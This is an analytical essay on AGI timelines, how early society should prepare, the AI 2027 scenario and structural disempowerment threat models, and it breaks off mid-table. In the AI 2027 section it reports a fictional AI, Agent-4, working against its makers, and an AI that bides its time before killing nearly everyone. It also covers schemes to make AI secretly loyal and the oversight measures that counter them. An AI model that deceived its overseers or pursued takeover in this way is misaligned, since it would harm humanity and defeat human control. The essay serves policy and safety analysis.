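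The reply is weaker on what people should do now. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that it is very hard to make promises to share power credible, so nobody yet knows how to enforce the kind of agreement that most needs to come early. Early rules may also be bad, since few of the important developments of the past century were foreseeable in 1925, and a treaty on digital minds written in 2026 could later look misguided. The paper suggests agreements that are temporary or that take effect only on a condition, for example once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. It also favours measures that would help with many problems at once, such as changing the procurement and confidentiality rules that stop civil servants in sensitive posts from using the best AI models. Those civil servants would then have the models, and know how to use them, when they have to start making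 decisions quickly.

### The cost of starting late

How much a nearer date adds to the urgency depends on how long the preparation takes. The following calculation is only an illustration and does not come from MacAskill and Moorhouse. Suppose that a reform takes five years and is useful only if it is complete before AGI arrives. Suppose also that AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it has not arrived already, with a median of $m$ years from now. A reform that starts today then has a $2^{-5/m}$ chance of being ready in time. If it starts in five years, its chance is $2^{-10/m}$. The cost of waiting is the difference:

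$$2^{-5/m} - 2^{-10/m}$$

The table gives the result for three medians, counted in years from 2025. The 22-year median is the surveyed AI researchers' forecast for machines that can do every task, the five-year median is the forecast on Metaculus's harder question, and the two-year median is close to the earliest dates from the heads of the laboratories. The last column gives the loss from the same five-year wait when a measure takes only one year.

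| Median time to AGI | Five-year reform ready in time if it starts now | If it starts in five years | Cost of waiting | Cost of waiting for a one-year measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 years | 85% | 73% | 12 points | 14 points |
| 5 years | 50% | 25% | 25 points | 44 points |
| 2 years | 18% | 3% | 15 points | 58 points |

Shortening the median from 22 years to five doubles the harm from delaying the slow reform. Shortening it further to two years reduces that harm, because the reform would probably be too late anyway. The harm is greatest when the median equals the time the reform takes. Someone who believes the laboratories' earliest dates therefore has less reason to begin a five-year reform than someone who believes Metaculus, but more reason to do whatever can be finished within a year.

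Another strategy is to delay AGI or slow the intelligence explosion after it. On the same numbers, a policy that moved the median from two years to five would raise the slow reform's chance of being ready from 18 to 50 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse list some ways to slow the explosion, such as compulsory safety tests before a company releases a model, though they think such rules would probably need international agreement. They also raise the idea of starting the explosion earlier, so that it spreads over more years and is less violent at its peak. That would leave people less time to prepare for it.

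The calculation treats a new system of income support that came into force two years after AGI as a failure, though it could still be very useful. It also leaves out what planners might learn by waiting, and what they would waste if AGI never came. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer the last point by comparing preparation to home insurance, which nobody can buy once the house is on fire. They think much of the preparation would cost little if it turned out not to be needed. That is fair for research and for training officials. It is less convincing for some of their other proposals, such as spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, which would cost a lot whether or not the explosion came.

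### Very short timelines and technical work

Someone who expects AGI in two years could use the table to argue against planning for society at all. If a five-year reform has an 82 per cent chance of being late, it may be better to put everyone on technical safety work, which could reduce the risk of a takeover by the next generation of models.

A nearer date leaves little time for slow reforms, but some non-technical work can be done quickly, including work that affects who will hold power. Companies write specifications for how their models should behave, and these have to cover conflicts between authorities. Suppose an AI system is told to uphold the US Constitution and to obey the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. MacAskill and Moorhouse want someone to settle beforehand how sure the system must be before it refuses. A company could write that rule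 in months. Many of the people suited to such work are lawyers, diplomats and economists, who would not otherwise be training models.

The objection also assumes somebody can know AGI is two years away. Toby Ord argues against planning around any single date in *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in 2026. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and he gives an 80 per cent chance that it is three to 100 years away. He defines transformative AI, roughly, as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that has doubled the rate of scientific progress. He thinks everyone should have a similarly wide range, because well-informed people disagree and nobody has a good reason to think everyone else is wrong.

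Even Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, one of the best-known short ones, spans many years. His median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task is 2030, but he gives a 10 per cent chance to dates after 2050. Ord divides this forecast by US presidential terms. The current term gets 28 per cent, the next 35 per cent, the one after that 13 per cent, and all later terms together 24 per cent. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would be wrong about two times in three.

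Ord criticises two responses he expects from ministers who hear about this uncertainty. One is to pick the plausible date that suits them. He compares this to a mayor ignoring a 20 per cent chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. The other is to wait for the experts to agree. He thinks they probably won't agree until the events have begun, when only crude emergency measures will be left. He wants governments and universities to do much more in case AI comes early. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond insuring against an early date and are betting on one.

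Ord's own example is a book, which takes about five years from the first plan to its influence on readers. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so although he once thought it was too late to write another book, the risk of being too late removes only a fifth of its expected value. The exponential formula gives a similar answer, since a five-year project has a 75 per cent chance of being ready in time if the median is 12 years away. Starting a research field or training students can take as long, and the results can grow for decades if there is time.

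Ord thinks slow work is not always the best choice. AI safety and governance get less attention now than he expects them to get later, so work that helps immediately has extra value, and he thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of a slow project finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best option about half the time once they account for AI timelines. That estimate supports spreading effort across a community, but it gives less guidance on what any one person should do.

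Later dates would also change what is worth proposing. Ord writes that by 2035 different companies might lead in AI, China might be ahead in chips and unemployment might be above 10 per cent. He recommends being more open to ideas that could not work today, and less willing to compromise one's values to please those now in charge. A plan to share AI profits that no finance minister would consider today could seem moderate after a few years of mass unemployment, but only if someone had worked out the details by then.

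### If the effects take decades

The remaining objection is that planners are focusing on the wrong date. In April 2025, five weeks after MacAskill and Moorhouse, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that rejects the idea of a sudden transformation. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but slowly, and they expect AI's effects to unfold over decades.

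Their argument is about what happens between an invention and its effects. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes four steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people choose to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. A hospital could buy scan-reading software within a year of its release, but might need another ten to settle who is liable for a missed tumour and how many radiologists to train. Some organisations barely change. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century equipment even though the drawbacks of keeping it are plain.

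If they are right, the lead-time calculation should use the date when the effects arrive, which could be decades away whatever anyone forecasts for AGI. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that neither disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 nor a breakthrough the next day should affect whether people accept their view. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. AI that improves itself would not change their minds either, because many of the obstacles are outside the AI system and a better design can't remove them. On this view, the changes in AGI forecasts between 2020 and 2025 should have had little influence on what society plans for.

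Narayanan and Kapoor are also sceptical about preparing for distant challenges. They write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend recent work, took their essay to mean that new AI safety laws would be premature and would aim at the wrong problems. Kokotajlo's record gives their scepticism some support. In 2021 he wrote an essay on what AI would be like by 2026, and they call its technical predictions eerily accurate. Its predictions about society were mostly wrong about the direction of change, as he conceded to one of them. If the same is true of MacAskill and Moorhouse's list, some of the challenges on it will never arise, and society will face others that it doesn't include.

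Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse less about what to do than this suggests. In slides on the essay, Narayanan sums up the advice for policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." Resilience is the ability to withstand and recover from harm, including harm nobody foresaw. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want broad preparation for surprises and want governments to adopt AI sooner. But they would add early agreements on power, space and digital minds, which Narayanan and Kapoor would probably compare to trying to predict the computer in 1780.

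In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan argued that their view of the labour market is separate from their view of AI's dangers, in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted only the first. Jobs change slowly because employers have to reorganise. An attacker who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers doesn't have to reorganise anything, so slow diffusion offers no protection against such attacks. They also wrote that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so restricting access gives defenders little time. They therefore want governments to pay for defences at schools, hospitals and power grids, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. They warn that none of this will happen without investment and planning. They think the US government is bad at this sort of coordinated work, which is a reason to start early.

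The objection is therefore strong for incomes but weak for attacks and seizures of power. A ruler with an automated army, for example, doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. Even for incomes, slow change can be very large. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that diffusion is slow, especially where safety is at stake, but accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of using such points to play down AI's impact. If AI took forty years to replace most paid work, countries would still need something other than wages to support people, though they would have time to experiment.

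The two sides disagree most about whether AI research has to wait for the rest of society. Second Thoughts explains that Narayanan and Kapoor see progress as coming from a long exchange between research and real-world use. An intelligence explosion would need much less of that exchange, because the companies that build AI researchers would also be the first to use them. They would have no outside customers to persuade and few professional rules to rewrite, and could use a new system the day it was ready. If that is enough to keep progress going, slow adoption in hospitals and ministries would leave those institutions less prepared for the results without delaying the explosion.

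## What AI 2027 says about society, and how it was received

On 3 April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and keeps its best systems to itself. OpenBrain gets most of the way to superintelligence while US unemployment is still in its usual range. Much of the text is about who loses work, who has a vote on what the company does next, and what everyone lives on afterwards.

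### How the authors arrived at 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the scenario with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who turned the draft into readable prose. They started with the period up to mid-2025, then repeatedly wrote what they thought would happen next until they reached an ending. They threw the draft away and started over many times. They also drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which people play governments and companies and react to one another's moves.

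This method produced one ending, in which OpenBrain races ahead and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. The authors then wrote a more hopeful ending from the same premises. They write in the AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* that this was harder, because they had to get from a difficult situation to a good outcome. The first ending is what they thought most plausible, and the second is their best guess at how people could stay in control from that starting point. They recommend neither, and in July 2026 they published their own plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026).

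The early part of AI 2027 is better supported than the rest. For 2025 and 2026, it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research in the scenario, and AI 2027 says the events of that year could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster than it describes.

AI 2027 uses the year 2027 because its writers thought AGI was most likely to arrive then, which is different from the year by which they expected an even chance of AGI. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 12 per cent in 2029, and spreads the remaining 48 per cent thinly over later years. The most likely single year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50 per cent until 2029.

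In *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post that accompanied the scenario, Alexander explains that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion also moved while the team was writing, from 2027 to 2028. They kept the story in 2027 because it was still his most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". The other authors had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one, which means there is roughly a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly. The year in the title made misunderstanding likely, and in November 2025 the team added a note to the website saying that their medians had been somewhat later than 2027 when they published the scenario.

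### Jobs and public opinion before the decisive vote

In AI 2027, junior programmers are the first to suffer, in late 2026. By then AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches, but people who can manage and check teams of AI systems are highly paid. The stock market has risen 30 per cent that year, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. In July 2027 OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheap AI remote worker that outperforms the company's typical employee. Firms almost stop hiring programmers. One American in ten considers an AI a close friend, but 60 per cent of the public disapprove of OpenBrain and 25 per cent approve.

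OpenBrain's own research moves much faster than anything outsiders can observe. AI 2027 measures its pace with a multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of research with AI produces as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it.

| Date in the scenario | Research multiplier inside OpenBrain | What people outside experience |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Some workers automate the routine parts of their jobs |
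| January 2027 | 3 | Junior programmers struggle, and OpenBrain withholds its newest model |
| March 2027 | 4 | OpenBrain has automated coding but has not released the system that does it |
| August 2027 | 25 | Anyone can hire the cheap remote worker, and the White House offers retraining and unemployment insurance |
| September and October 2027 | 50 | AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, and unemployment is up by about one point in a year |

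The vote that decides the rest of the story takes place in October 2027. In the race ending, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future, and the large job losses come in 2028. A government that waited for bad unemployment figures would therefore act too late. This argument for early planning is separate from the one about how long reforms take, because even a government that could pass an income-support law in a month would have no obvious reason to act until somebody else had made the more important decision.

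AI 2027 also leaves open what happens to most of the people who lose their jobs to AI. If we assume for illustration that a third of all jobs could be done remotely, AI would have taken over about 8 per cent of jobs by October 2027. Unemployment rises by one percentage point, so most of those people must have found other work, or stopped looking, within a year or two. AI 2027 mentions that AI has created some new jobs and that economists disagree about its effects. The only new jobs it describes in any detail are managing AI and advising firms on how to use it, and it is hard to believe that most displaced bookkeepers and call-centre staff moved into work of that kind.

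### Who gets to decide

In February 2027 a White House staffer drafts a memo with options ranging from business as usual to nationalising OpenBrain. The president listens to his advisers from the technology industry and settles for stricter security requirements in a defence contract. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project says Congress and the courts don't step in because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. OpenBrain tells the White House what it is doing because only the executive branch could stop it.

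Most of the public learns about the newest system only in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times* suggesting that the system, Agent-4, is working against its makers. Congress issues subpoenas. The administration, which also worries that OpenBrain has become too powerful, creates an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives. Some researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

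In one ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on and humanity goes extinct. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down and the future is prosperous, so the outcome depends on two members changing their minds. The tally is invented, but it makes unusually clear where AI 2027 places power. By that point a few people can settle the matter, and the public can influence the decision only by frightening them.

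The slowdown concentrates power further. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders agree in return for a place in the merged project. The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that some of the people involved fantasise about taking over the world, and could do it by making the AI systems secretly loyal to them.

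Several things stop them. OpenBrain has gone back to AI systems whose reasoning people can read, which makes a hidden loyalty much harder to conceal. The committee must approve any change to the document that governs how the AI behaves. Members can also read the logs of each other's conversations with the AI, so nobody can get superintelligent help in plotting against a colleague. As the 2028 election approaches, the same rule stops members from getting secret campaign advice. After an argument, the committee gives both major parties equal access, partly from idealism and partly because someone might leak the story if it didn't.

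AI 2027 does not present this as democracy. The AI Futures Project's *Summary* titles the passage "OpenBrain Committee takeover" and adds that, thankfully, the committee uses its power mostly well. Alexander calls the result "technofeudalism". The hopeful ending solves alignment in the sense that the AI does what its controllers want, but it leaves who those controllers should be to luck and a set of rules about log files.

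### What people live on in the two endings

Ordinary life is almost the same in both endings of AI 2027 for the first year or so. In the race ending, by mid-2028, OpenBrain's AI handles the loss of jobs for the government so skilfully that people are "happy to be replaced". The slowdown ending describes October 2028 in almost the same words, with a different name for the AI. In both, tax revenue rises as fast as output, and politicians who take advice from AI become generous towards people who have lost their jobs.

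The repetition may be partly a joke about how little people could tell from their own lives. In the race ending, the AI bides its time while displaced workers earn high salaries building robot factories in special economic zones, where the government has waived most regulations. The AI gives them detailed instructions over their phones. By late 2029 most people, including political leaders, either live on a very generous basic income or pretend to do their old jobs, and most diseases have cures. Then in mid-2030 the AI, which wants the land, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

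The slowdown ending briefly describes a society. Basic income and foreign aid end poverty even in developing countries. Anyone who owned the right AI investments becomes far richer than everyone else, and flats in Manhattan are still scarce. Almost all government revenue comes from taxing the AI companies, or perhaps from nationalising them, which AI 2027 compares to a poor country living off its oil fields. Some people do makeshift government jobs, while others take up religion or reject consumerism. Everyone has a superintelligent adviser on their phone that answers honestly "except on certain topics", and the government runs a surveillance system that it uses mostly against real crime.

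This passage comes closest to the subject of the workshops held later in the year. Some people in the story want to ask the AI how society should be organised. Others object that it is so persuasive that asking would amount to letting it decide. AI 2027 does not resolve the argument. The government lets most people find their own way, and the story turns to rockets within a year.

### What the scenario leaves thin

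*AI 2027* doesn't describe anyone's wages or rent. It gives the number of robots produced each month and estimates computing power in detail, but it doesn't put a figure on the basic income or explain which tax pays for it. It also doesn't explain why politicians keep paying it once the AI companies no longer need workers and the army no longer needs soldiers. Its answer is in effect that superintelligent AI handles the transition well. In the race ending, the AI has a motive to do so because contented people don't resist, while in the slowdown ending a good transition depends on the committee wanting one.

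Kokotajlo was not much more specific when the columnist Ross Douthat asked him about it in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Like Korinek, he expects AGI to take any new jobs as well. Asked what people would do all day, he imagined that they would protest and that companies and governments would "buy them off with handouts". That may well be an accurate prediction of how politicians would behave, but it leaves open whether the handouts would last and whether people could refuse the terms.

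Law is nearly absent from AI 2027. Congress sends subpoenas and, in the slowdown ending, passes a few COVID-style payments. No court hears a case that affects the story, and the takeover of the trailing companies succeeds because their leaders agree not to sue. This gap matters most in the special economic zones. Douthat objected that robot factories need land and supply chains, which people still control, and he would bet on five to ten years between the design of a robot plumber and mass production. Kokotajlo thought it would be substantially faster because governments would remove regulations to keep up with China. He could be right about the incentive, but planning disputes, strikes and lawsuits are how people usually slow down a government in a hurry. AI 2027 offers little argument for its strong political claim that hardly anyone would manage to use them.

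In AI 2027, countries other than the United States and China mostly watch. European leaders hold summits and demand a pause. Later, countries in the Middle East, Africa and South America recognise "their growing irrelevance in global affairs". In the slowdown ending, AI systems help to overthrow the Chinese government in 2030, and countries join a world government that uses the name of the United Nations but is obviously under American control. AI 2027 covers this in about two paragraphs, although for someone in Brazil or Nigeria it is the most important political event in the story.

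AI 2027 acknowledges that it leaves things out. A footnote to the slowdown ending lists decisions that somebody would have to make for everyone, such as who owns resources in space, what rights digital minds have, and whether parents may use AI to make sure their children never lose their faith. The footnote then refers readers to the list of grand challenges in MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper.

### What a dated story can do that a probability cannot

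AI 2027 tells its story month by month, so it has to specify whether the president knows about AGI, who told him, and what he does the following week. A forecast that gives AGI a 20 per cent chance by the end of 2027 can leave those questions open. The scenario has an entry for March 2028 only because there is a presidential election that year. Writing that entry meant asking whether the governing party would get to use an AI that was the best campaign adviser in the world, a question that a general discussion of "concentration of power" could easily miss.

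Some of these details are useful to people writing rules now. In the scenario, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with the British government's AI Security Institute before deployment. But the promise defines deployment as release to outside customers, so in May 2027 the institute knows nothing about OpenBrain's best model, which the company is using only internally. Anyone drafting such an agreement today can fix this by changing the definition, whether or not they accept the scenario's timeline.

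Kokotajlo and colleagues defend the method in a similar way, comparing it to the American military's war games about Taiwan. Nobody expects those games to predict a war, but they make planners notice connections between events. They also point out that concrete predictions let people check afterwards who was right.

Detail can mislead readers because it makes a story more convincing while making it less probable. If a scenario depends on ten developments, and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all ten is about 11 per cent. AI 2027 says clearly that it describes one of many possible futures, but readers remember the story better than the disclaimer. They may prepare for China to steal an American model, or for a committee vote, because they can picture those events.

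Writing more than one scenario helps with this. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, a European foresight study, presents several and recommends testing policies against all of them. A later variation on *AI 2027* shows how much a single assumption can matter. In the original, OpenBrain's American competitors start three to nine months behind. The introduction to *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and the scenario gives OpenBrain two rivals that are only one month behind. OpenBrain's committee could then vote to slow down and simply lose the lead to another company. Slowing AI down would require an agreement among companies or a law, which are the parts of the political system that *AI 2027* covers least.

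### A slower story with more of society in it

Alexander names a predecessor to *AI 2027*: *A History of the Future, 2025–2040*, which Rudolf Laine published in February 2025 under the pen name L Rudolf L. It covers fifteen years, compared with about five in *AI 2027*. Office work declines during the late 2020s and ends as a mass occupation only in the 2030s, after which an economy run by robots develops. Laine separately discusses business strategy, social movements, new kinds of jobs and what life is like in the 2030s.

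The slower pace changes what he can write about. In *AI 2027*, roughly a year passes between the first cheap AI remote worker and an economy that AI is transforming, so people have time to protest but hardly any time to organise. Over a decade, professions can fight for rules that protect their jobs, companies can discover which customers will pay for human service, and AI can be the main issue in several elections. These processes would determine whether a basic income survives, and someone planning for society after AGI would want to influence them.

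Laine's story has its own weakness. Errors accumulate over its fifteen years, so a mistake about the politics of 2028 affects everything he writes about 2035. A planner might sensibly use *AI 2027* to consider who controls the first very capable systems, and Laine's story to consider how people live with them. The choice also depends on timelines, because Laine's decade of adjustment never happens if the intelligence explosion comes first.

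### Who read it

In their 2026 introduction to the team's next scenario, Rodriguez and Cox write that millions of people read *AI 2027*, including Vice President JD Vance. "Millions" is a round figure from people promoting the sequel, not a count of visits to the site. The claim about Vance is better supported, because he told Douthat in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. The scenario is therefore one of very few documents about AGI known to have reached the top of the American government. That Vance read it doesn't mean he believed it or committed to acting on it.

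Yoshua Bengio, the world's most-cited computer scientist, recommended AI 2027, and its website quotes him. He endorsed the exercise more than the date. He wrote that nobody has a crystal ball, but that this type of scenario can help people notice important questions and see what the risks might look like in practice.

Douthat's reaction was probably more typical of a busy reader. He told Kokotajlo that he had spent about two hours thinking dark thoughts about the future, and had then gone back to tariffs, the new pope and his children. The scenario interested him enough to give Kokotajlo a long interview, but most people have no obvious way to act on a story about losing control of the world within three years. The researchers and policy organisations who could turn it into a project were a much smaller audience.

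### The dispute over the timeline model

The authors supported the date with a model, and its main component extends METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The milestone it forecasts is a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AGI company does, much faster and more cheaply. They assumed that this requires completing 80 per cent of tasks that take a person about a year. AI starts at 30 minutes, the first doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes 15 per cent less time than the one before. The number of months needed for $n$ doublings is then

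$$T = 4\,(1 + 0.85 + 0.85^2 + \dots + 0.85^{\,n-1}) = \frac{4\,(1-0.85^{\,n})}{0.15}$$

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 4,000 times 30 minutes, which is 12 doublings. The formula gives 23 months for them, so starting from 30 minutes in early 2025, it reaches a working year in early 2027, when the superhuman coder appears in the story. If every doubling took four months, it would take four years. At the seven-month average that METR found for the period since 2019, it would take seven.

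In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, and its most damaging objection concerns this curve. However large $n$ becomes, $T$ never exceeds $4/0.15$, so AI reaches tasks of unlimited length within about 27 months of the start. The forecast therefore barely depends on the evidence about what AI can currently do, which ought to be its strongest part. If AI in early 2025 had managed only 30-second tasks, 60 times shorter, the formula would delay the superhuman coder by just over two months.

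The curve also fits the past badly. It implies that each doubling took longer than the next. Extended backwards from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about 55 minutes in February 2025, it gives a two-second horizon in about 2014, but GPT-2 had that horizon in 2019.

Lifland replied that summer. He accepted that parts of the model were wrong and corrected them, but he defended the idea that doublings will get faster. AI 2027 had given three reasons for it: going from one-month to two-month projects seems to be a smaller step for people than going from one day to two, AI will increasingly speed up its own development, and the trend since 2024 had already been faster than the earlier one. There is also a logical argument for faster doublings, since an AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches.

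These are good reasons to expect some acceleration at some stage, but they don't show that it had begun by 2025 or that 15 per cent is the right amount. With 5 per cent, the formula gives 37 months and the superhuman coder arrives in early 2028. The objection about the starting point is a little weaker than it looks, since someone who had observed 30-second AI would presumably have estimated a slower first doubling as well. Even so, the result comes mainly from a number that the authors chose by judgement. Their model's median was 2028 once they allowed for uncertainty in such numbers, and their personal medians ran from 2028 to 2030, so the model added less to their own opinions than its apparent precision suggests. None of this affects the account of the committee or the basic income, which could follow a superhuman coder in 2032 as easily as in 2027.

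### How 2025 compared with the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026 and updated that July, Kokotajlo and Lifland compared their scenario with events. They initially estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario had predicted. They judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on schedule. One clear miss was SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software problems. They had forecast a score of 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, scored about 75 per cent.

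At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the 23 months from publication to the superhuman coder become 35, which moves it from March 2027 to about March 2028. This estimate is crude, because progress in the scenario speeds up and an early delay could have larger effects later. It is close to the date Kokotajlo reached by a different method. According to the AI Futures Project, in early 2026 his median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers moved to mid-2028.

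The forecasters graded their own work, which is a reason for some caution, although they reported that events had moved more slowly than they predicted. The larger limitation is that the scenario's predictions for 2025 are about AI agents, test scores, data centres and company revenue. AI 2027 does not forecast a broken job market for junior programmers or mass protest until late 2026, and its government takes no important decision until 2027. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay mostly got social predictions of this kind wrong. For example, it predicted a flood of AI propaganda, which had not appeared when Alexander reviewed his record.

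## How short timelines bear on structural threat models

In *AI 2027*, people keep or lose control of AI in a single committee vote. Two other works from the first four months of 2025 describe how people could lose influence over their economy and government without any such moment, because firms and states gradually stop needing them. These are structural threat models, since the harm doesn't require anyone to plot it. How likely this kind of harm is depends both on how soon AGI arrives and on how fast AI changes society afterward.

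### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why institutions serve people at all. Their answer includes deliberate control through voting, strikes, boycotts and choices about what to buy, but it puts more weight on institutions' dependence on people, a form of control that nobody designed. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so both do worse when they treat people badly. This dependence is hard to notice because no society has ever existed without it.

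AI could end the dependence on people through a series of sensible decisions. A retailer lets an AI system choose its suppliers because the system compares them faster than its buyers can. A competitor that has a person approve every order becomes slower and more expensive. Employing people also brings payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, few of which have an equivalent for AI. Fewer students train for work they expect AI to take over, so employers have fewer people to choose from and turn to AI sooner.

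People who lose their wages also lose their influence as customers. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of US GDP, so companies mostly make what households will pay for. If households' share of the money shrinks, companies have more reason to serve one another and the AI systems that do their purchasing. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich and may get richer, but have less and less influence over what the economy does. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities while entertainment is almost free. A government might notice either version late. In a simplified model that the paper takes from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

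The paper's argument about culture is more speculative. Ideologies that ruin the people who hold them have usually died out, because their communities lost to healthier ones. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such an ideology going without a healthy community behind it. The paper's example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its conversations, which became part of the training data for later models, and some other companies' models now adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm and spread largely because people found it interesting, so it is weak evidence that culture could continue without people.

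The state depends on people for more than taxes. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the families they come from risks losing their support. Officials also use discretion when they apply the law. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove the check that police and soldiers provide, and AI systems that draft and interpret laws could weaken the check that officials provide.

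A healthy institution can correct a failing one, as when a parliament regulates a harmful industry, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can also pass the other way. For example, a company that saves money by replacing its staff with AI can spend some of it on lobbying against rules that would slow further replacements. Even a successful correction can create a new weakness. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, household budgets recover, but people then depend for their income on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

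At the end of this process, people cannot command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case they cannot keep themselves alive. This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. But depending on AI does not have to lead that far. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the existential danger lies in people permanently losing the means to challenge and revise decisions. By that test, a city that lets AI run its traffic lights has lost nothing vital as long as the council can take back control and has engineers who know how to do it. If the engineers retire and nobody replaces them, the council keeps its legal authority over the lights but can no longer use it.

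### From a hiring freeze to the intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) tell a similar story that begins inside a firm. Laine also wrote the fifteen-year scenario that influenced *AI 2027*. The two start from the premise that there is "a very real chance AGI arrives in the next few years". They imagine a chief executive in 2030 who can buy an AI system that works 20 per cent faster and 10 per cent better than any junior employee. The system does one employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs.

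In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect most firms to respond cautiously to AI at first. They call the process by which AI replaces workers from the most junior upward "pyramid replacement", because a large office-based firm has many junior staff at the bottom and a few executives at the top.

1. The firm hires fewer entry-level staff but dismisses nobody.
2. Entry-level hiring ends, and hiring for the level above shrinks.
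3. A recession or a bad quarter gives the firm a reason to dismiss its most junior staff, and some managers start to go too.
4. AI does almost every job in the firm.
5. Only the top executives remain, and they direct large numbers of AI agents.
6. At a small number of firms, the board replaces the executives as well.

Drago and Laine consider the last stage the most speculative. They also expect unions, regulation and sceptical managers to slow the process, and some industries to resist it much longer than others. The first stage matters politically because it attracts so little attention. A graduate who gets no reply to a job application has no employer to strike against and may not know that AI was the reason. By the time the firm starts dismissing people, it already needs its remaining staff less than before.

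The second part of their argument is about capital, meaning money and the things it buys for production, such as factories and data centres. Rich investors currently have trouble turning money into results because they need talented people, who are rare, hard to identify, and often more interested in their own projects than in a higher salary. An AI system working as a researcher would have none of these drawbacks, and investors could make as many copies of it as the supply of chips allowed. An investment fund could start hundreds of AI-run companies without having to find founders for them.

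Very talented people without money would then lose the usual route to wealth and influence, and those who already owned capital would keep their lead. In the best case Drago and Laine describe, society resembles a richer, more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone can change their position. In a worse case, the descendants of people who happened to own the right assets, or to work at OpenAI, before AGI form a permanent aristocracy.

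The "curse" in their title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens worse than their wealth would suggest. In an economy that runs on skilled work, a good school eventually pays for itself through taxes, but a government that gets its money from oil has much less financial reason to build one. Drago and Laine expect income from AI to affect governments in the same way, but more strongly, because oil runs out and takes workers to extract. They suggest watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

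### A richer government that needs its workers less

A government can gain money and lose its dependence on workers at the same time. Suppose, in an invented example that comes from neither work, that a country taxes all income at a flat 30 per cent and its workers own no capital. AI then triples output while labour's share of income falls from 60 to 10 per cent.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
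| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Tax paid by workers | 18 | 9 |
| Tax paid by owners of capital | 12 | 81 |
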